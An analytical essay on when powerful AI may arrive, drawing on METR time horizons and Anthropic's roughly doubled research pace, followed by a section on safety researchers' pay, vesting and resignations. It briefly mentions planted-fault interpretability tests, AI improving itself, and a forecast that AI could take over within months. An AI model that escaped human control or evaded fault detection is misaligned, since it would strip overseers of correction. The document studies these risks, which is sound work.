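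Models also partly meet the clause on long autonomous work, but estimates of their progress differ enormously. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes people. In METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 Anthropic model, reached four hours at 80% success.

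The companies' figures for their own work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. METR's original tasks were also ones that a computer could mark, whereas requests inside a company are often vague.

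OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of when agents might manage a 40-hour week of work. If they succeeded half the time on three-hour tasks in October 2026, they need 3.7 doublings to handle tasks about 13 times as long. At one doubling every four months, they would reach 40 hours in early 2028, and at one every eight months, in spring 2029. For 80% success, they start from Naam's figure of 16 minutes and need 7.2 doublings, which would take until early 2029 even at the faster rate. Dependable week-long work in 2027 would therefore require task lengths to double considerably faster.

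These dates are approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that moves a date by about five months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than its two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, progress from 16 minutes may look fast at first and then slow down.

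The clause on copies is also partly met. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000, so some people probably run many agents at once. But OpenAI's figures don't give the number of copies, and copies count towards the definition only if each one is good enough. A million copies of a system that fails at nearly two-thirds of day-long tasks would produce an enormous amount of work for people to check.

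Nobody has shown the speed that Amodei described. METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long they take the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff later estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and one person's gain may not speed up the whole company. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

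### Anthropic's doubled pace

Even so, this doubling is the best evidence for an early date. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, though it called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

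METR's researchers then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. METR added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

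Anthropic's own position changed within days. On 2 November it told investors that no existing model had crossed the threshold, though the threshold might soon be reached. It also admitted that it had once failed to notice a large rise in its research speed in time, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the version of 10 November it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The rule covers doublings that Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed, so the change does not mean that a much better model appeared in between.

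If powerful AI were four years away at the pace of 2024 and early 2025, it would take about two years at 1.9 times that pace and arrive around the start of 2029. Across METR's range, it would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2030. Powerful AI in 2027 would then require the pace to keep rising, which Amodei and others fear. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

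The doubling itself could be an overestimate. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR noted that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training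 on its own.

The finding surprised informed outsiders, which is some evidence that it is more than company optimism. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

But faster progress towards automated research does not mean that progress will explode once research is automated. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which helps less if experiments have to wait for computing power. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents any large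 gain, though it could still matter later.

Anthropic has also begun to slow this process. It bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training its last three internal models in July, August to September, and September to October. The longer wait would exceed most of the gaps between them, so Anthropic often could not use a new model to help develop the next one.

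### The deadlines for safety work in 2027

The four years OpenAI gave itself to solve superintelligence alignment end in July 2027, about seven months from now. Researchers' documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, as OpenAI hired people and moved others over, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack. This reverses what the Superalignment team experienced, but it comes in the last of the four years, when the work is already well behind Leike's schedule.

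OpenAI's standard was a solution that would convince other safety researchers. In September Amodei said that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if people used it for alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). It would be odd to want that time if a convincing solution were months away. OpenAI's deadline has not yet passed, but the company will almost certainly miss it.

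Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems "by 2027", which could mean the start of that year, now weeks away, or the end. The prospectus warning about flaws that are hard to detect is weak evidence that the company had not met this goal by October. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, partly to improve alignment, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

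In 2025, describing what success might look like, Amodei said that brain scans of a model would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable systems. If Anthropic publishes a pass mark for these scans by the end of 2027, and a failed scan can stop a release, that would be good evidence that the company trusts them.

Anthropic could also test the aim directly by repeating its planted-fault exercise on many models and reporting false alarms as well as detections. If 100 of 1,000 models had a fault, a scan that caught 80% of the faulty models but wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy ones would flag 80 faulty models and 90 healthy ones. Anthropic could truthfully say it had detected most of the problems, although more than half the alarms were false.

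### Why "as soon as" is hard to prove wrong

Amodei's phrase "as soon as 2026 or 2027" could mean a small chance or a large one, so it will be almost impossible to show that he was wrong if powerful AI does not exist at the end of 2027, and he would deserve only limited credit if it did.

If forecasts came with probabilities, readers could use a missed date to adjust their trust in each forecaster. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a bold one gives it 60%, and a reader trusts them equally. If it doesn't arrive, the cautious forecaster gave that outcome 90% and the bold one 40%, so the reader's trust in the cautious forecaster should rise from 50% to 69% (90 ÷ 130). One miss would not discredit the bold forecaster, but several similar misses would.

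In its 2025 web summary, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. This will probably prove wrong within months, because people still direct the research even with Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic's statement to the government that the technology "will be built" by January 2029 could also prove wrong, but it is too early to tell.

If powerful AI is late, a company could also use a slowdown as an excuse, arguing that it would have come on time if developers hadn't slowed down. A fair forecast would therefore state in advance how much slowing it allows for. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race between companies only months apart, but six weeks can't explain a forecast that misses by two years.

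Vague terms, like vague verbs, make claims hard to check. In October Jack Clark of Anthropic said that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He meant that AI has begun to speed up discovery, but he did not say what measurement would prove him wrong. His economic scenario is easier to check, since US output would have to grow about 9% a year to rise from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. But he presented it as an extreme case, so slower growth would not prove him wrong either.

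To make their claims checkable, the companies would have to name a test, a date, a probability and an outside judge:

- Anthropic already has a probability, since Amodei gave powerful AI about even odds within one to three years in early 2026. It lacks a test. Outside experts in ten fields could set projects lasting a week, for example, and compare the results with those of leading scientists without knowing which were which.
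- OpenAI would have to say what counts as superintelligence, whether "this decade" includes 2030, and how likely it thinks arrival is. For its March 2028 target, it could promise a success rate on week-long tasks, since it already publishes such rates for shorter ones.
- Google DeepMind's researchers have the most precise definition, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but would need to list the tasks and replace "plausible" with a number.

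It matters who judges whether a threshold has been met, because companies can interpret their own results generously. Anthropic's threshold was unusually precise, yet the company reported being below it when METR thought "roughly two" would have been a better description.

### Forecasts and what to look for by the end of 2027

Current forecasts range from months to decades, partly because they describe different events. Thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi himself puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. A year ago, before METR's findings, Shah estimated that AI would take about a decade to be barely on par with human AI researchers. Naam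 thinks the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

| Claim | Evidence for it by the end of 2027 | Evidence against it by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI as soon as 2026 or 2027 | Agents finish most week-long projects alone in many fields, and outside experts rate the work as highly as that of leading scientists | Agents still fail most such projects, or succeed only where a computer can check the answer |
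| Anthropic: interpretability reliably detects most model problems by 2027 | Outsiders plant faults, and scans find most of them with few false alarms | Scans miss most planted faults, or have no influence on releases |
| OpenAI: superintelligence could arrive this decade | AI does nearly all AI research, and each generation improves faster than the last | The pace of improvement falls back to that of 2024 despite more spending |
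| OpenAI: alignment of superintelligence solved by July 2027 | Independent safety researchers accept a published solution | July passes without one |
| Google DeepMind: AGI plausible by 2030 | Success on real office work rises quickly, including where it takes judgement | Gains stay confined to coding and mathematics |

Outsiders may not see all of this evidence when it appears. Anthropic's best models in October were unreleased, and METR saw their results only because the company invited it in. Anthropic has since paused new frontier releases until it can detect misuse better. The strongest systems in December 2027 could again be unavailable to the public, so the evidence available to outsiders will depend partly on how much access the companies give outside evaluators and how much they let those evaluators publish.

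## Pay, equity and colleagues: why researchers joined and left

The laboratories also offered safety researchers high salaries, shares in fast-growing companies, access to unreleased models and some of the best colleagues in the field. Any of these could attract someone who thought AGI was thirty years away. It is hard to tell how much forecasts of imminent AGI helped recruitment, but the advertised pay and the accounts of people who joined and left offer some evidence.

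### What the jobs paid

Between 9 January and 12 March 2026, Anthropic raised the bottom of the salary range for its Alignment Science job by 11% and the top by 47%. OpenAI's advertised salaries for safety research were similar. Both companies also offered shares.

| Company | Job | Online in | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment Science researcher or engineer | January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 |
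| Anthropic | Alignment Science researcher or engineer | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | June 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment researcher | June 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment research program manager | June 2026 | $162,000–$240,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher on monitoring models' written reasoning | August 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 |
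| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | September 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 |

If predictions of imminent AGI were a major reason researchers joined, Anthropic should have been able to pay less than OpenAI, because Anthropic's chief executive gave the earliest dates. But by March, Anthropic's pay range for alignment researchers was at least as high as the one OpenAI advertised in June. This is weak evidence that the predictions did not reduce what Anthropic had to pay, since it may have attracted better researchers for the same money.

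Shares are a large part of the offer. When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, one commenter said the company offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 in total. If that is right, and about $330,000 of it was salary, shares made up roughly 40% of the package.

Pay probably matters most when someone chooses between a laboratory and the government or a non-profit. Axios concluded that talent was flocking to private companies instead of government. If a government institute offered $150,000 a year and a laboratory offered $400,000 plus $200,000 in shares a year, the laboratory job would pay $1.8 million more over four years. An applicant who took it might sincerely believe that AGI is near and that the laboratory is the best place to prepare, but the higher pay would also be a reason to accept, so the decision alone would not show which reason was stronger.

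Pay explains much less about why someone at a laboratory works on safety than about why they joined, because other teams there would often hire the same person. Carlsmith worried that if companies paid safety staff less, to keep them independent, some good researchers would switch to capabilities work.

Anthropic's advertisement also promoted the work itself. It described AI research as "big science", in which a single cohesive team works on a few large projects, and told applicants that reading its recent papers was the easiest way to understand its direction. An ambitious researcher may find this work as attractive as the salary, regardless of when AGI arrives. Anthropic also sponsors visas, which gives researchers whose right to stay in the country depends on the job another reason not to resign.

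### Vesting, golden handcuffs and exit agreements

Employees usually have to stay for a while to earn the shares a company grants them, a process known as vesting. At Anthropic nothing vests in the first six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher there. Staff at a private company often cannot sell vested shares until it arranges a sale, and most holders of Anthropic's newly listed shares may have to wait until about May 2027 to sell.

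Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $800,000, which vest evenly over four years, except that none vest until the six-month mark. Someone who leaves after four months gets nothing, while staying two more months would have brought $100,000. If the share price then doubles, the unvested shares rise in value from $700,000 to $1.4 million, so resigning means giving up twice as much money. 80,000 Hours warned readers about these "golden handcuffs", whose effect grows fastest at the companies that are doing best.

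Equity can keep people at a company even if they care little about money for themselves. According to an Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith, the company matches relatively early staff three to one when they donate up to half of their equity, and later staff one to one on up to a quarter. A later employee with $1 million in shares could give away $250,000 and have the charity receive $500,000. Employees who left before their shares vested would give up these donations too. Carlsmith thought many effective altruists should be glad that Anthropic's staff had not refused their equity, depending on how much the staff end up giving and to whom.

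According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI also used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. It ended the practice only after a public outcry. A former employee's silence in those years is poor evidence that they left content, because they may have signed such an agreement. Critics have also objected to secret non-disparagement agreements at Anthropic, a controversy that Carlsmith acknowledged when he joined.

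Before accepting an offer, an applicant can ask when the first shares vest, whether the company can take back vested shares, and what it asks people to sign when they leave.

### How a near date changes the offer

The belief that AGI is near can make a job's pay look better as well as making the work feel urgent. Two applicants who care only about money might each be offered $200,000 a year in shares. The first expects the share price to stay where it is. The second thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within a few years and multiplies the price by ten, and a 50% chance that the price halves. The second applicant would therefore value the shares at 5.25 times as much (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about $1.05 million a year. A laboratory would attract people who expect AGI soon even if none of them cared about safety.

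People who expect AI to replace researchers by 2030 have another selfish reason to hurry, because they may have only a few years left to earn a researcher's salary. Shares in the company whose models replace them are a form of insurance. Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity included security, helping his family, funding his own projects and keeping his options open "in an uncertain world".

But the shares are worth little to someone who expects AGI to arrive soon and end in disaster. Another commenter on Carlsmith's announcement wrote that there is no use in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before you spend the money. The offer is therefore most attractive to someone who thinks AGI is near and will probably go well. If this affects who accepts, laboratories will end up with safety staff who are more hopeful than safety researchers in general. This fits Carlsmith's impression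 that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic.

Equity can also bias decisions after someone joins. If delaying a model would cut the share price by 30%, a researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $600,000 from the delay. Carlsmith accepted that this conflict of interest was real, particularly for a decision as large as dropping out of the AI race. He decided to take the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also noted that refusing shares would not remove the problem, because someone who depends on a cash salary may be just as reluctant to make trouble.

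### Four accounts of joining and leaving

Carlsmith thought his background in philosophy suited the work on Claude's character, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how they worked. He described the stakes as rising rapidly, which implies some urgency, but both of these reasons for joining would have applied even if powerful AI were ten years away.

Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute, where he started in April 2024, and wrote about the experience in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He joined because he thought technical safety research was too slow, coordination among developers lacked resources, and governments had a large part to play. At the time he also assumed that most of the safety research he would want to do fitted better inside an AI company, a view he now calls "a bad take". Some work does need a company's largest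 training runs or full access to the inside of its best models, but he thinks people in laboratories easily come to see this work as the important part. He attributes the narrowness of their research partly to groupthink.

Irving's account weakens the third step of the urgency argument, that people can do safety work best inside a frontier laboratory, and he has worked both inside and outside such laboratories. He had a stake in the question, since he was recruiting a successor and planning to start a non-profit for alignment research. He was leaving the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He did use timing to recruit, writing that this was an especially good moment to work on AI governance in government because the public debate was changing, but he gave no date for AGI.

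Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026. *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reported that he wanted work closer to his values. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and that they were already unfolding. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) added that he cited pressures within the organisation. His letter was very urgent about the present state of the world, and it would have made sense even from someone with no forecast for AGI.

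Coxon's resignation on 8 September is the clearest case of a researcher leaving in part because he expected AGI soon. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Queally's *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*. He found its safety efforts earnest but decided that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

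He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". If so, staff heard more about dates from each other than applicants did from the job advertisements, and the dates may have done more to keep staff working hard than to recruit them. This is one person's account of private conversations, though it fits what Amodei had been writing since January.

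Coxon left after four months, so his shares would have vested in early November, less than two weeks before Anthropic's stock began trading. He could not have known the exact day, but the press was already reporting plans for a listing that autumn. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but the temporary ban on improving AI that he suggested would probably lower their value too. Giving up a large sum is good evidence that he believed what he said, but not that his dates were accurate.

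A near date for AGI may also explain why he did not wait for his shares to vest. If things could be out of control by the end of 2027, he had about 16 months left, and waiting would have used up two of them. A near date makes unvested equity a stronger reason to stay for someone who expects the company to succeed, but it can make it a weaker one for someone who thinks the work is doing harm.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

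Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Hubinger as adding that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about AI that improves itself, which was "happening faster than we thought".

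Their different jobs may explain their different choices. Coxon made models more powerful, so if AGI was near and dangerous, his own work was bringing the danger closer. Hubinger and Marks work on reducing the danger, so the same forecast makes their work more urgent. The forecast makes whatever someone is already doing matter more, but to decide whether to join or leave, they still have to judge whether that work helps.

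People outside the laboratories also hold such beliefs. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI with consequences as severe as human extinction. That is close to Hubinger's figure, and most researchers who held such views presumably never applied for a safety job. The belief may therefore be common among people who join without being their deciding reason for joining.

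Colleagues may also influence people more than money does. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, an Anthropic employee with equity said that it contributed only a tiny fraction of the pressure on their judgement, and that friends, a stable high-status job and the feeling of being among those in the know mattered more. Others replied that people are poor judges of what influences them. Both could be right, since someone can underrate the influence of money and still be correct that the people around them matter more.

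### How far to trust the stated reasons

Researchers who publicly explain why they left are not a representative sample of those who leave. Suppose 100 researchers leave AI companies in a year, ten because they fear a disaster and 90 because of a better offer, a family move or a quarrel with a manager. If five of the first group and two of the second write publicly about their reasons, five of the seven public accounts will cite fear of a disaster, although it caused only ten of the 100 departures. These numbers are invented, but the real bias is almost certainly in the same direction, because a person who leaves for higher pay has little reason to write an open letter.

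Attention also distorts the picture of why researchers leave. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the time Axios spoke to him. More senior people had been giving similar warnings since 2023, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread when so many others had not. An applicant who reads one famous resignation learns a lot about that person's reasons for leaving, but almost nothing about how often people leave for those reasons.

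Accounts of joining are likely to favour the employer, because new staff want to get along with the company. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff at both his old and new workplaces before he published it. He still wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction, so the review did not remove everything awkward. But a recruit who joined mainly for the pay would be unlikely to write an essay saying so.

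These accounts can show that at least one informed person took a reason seriously enough to act on it. They are most convincing when they include details that go against the writer's interest, such as Carlsmith's wish for the money or Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. They can't show how many researchers who joined would have turned down the job if they had expected AGI in 2050.

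The companies are better placed than outsiders to find out why researchers joined. They know which candidates turned them down, how much they offered and often where those candidates went instead. They could also ask new employees when they expect AGI and whether they would have joined without that belief. The end of Anthropic's share restrictions in 2027 may give outsiders a cruder test. If many safety researchers resign once they can sell their shares, the money was probably keeping some of them there. If few resign, the result will be harder to interpret, because most will still have unvested shares.
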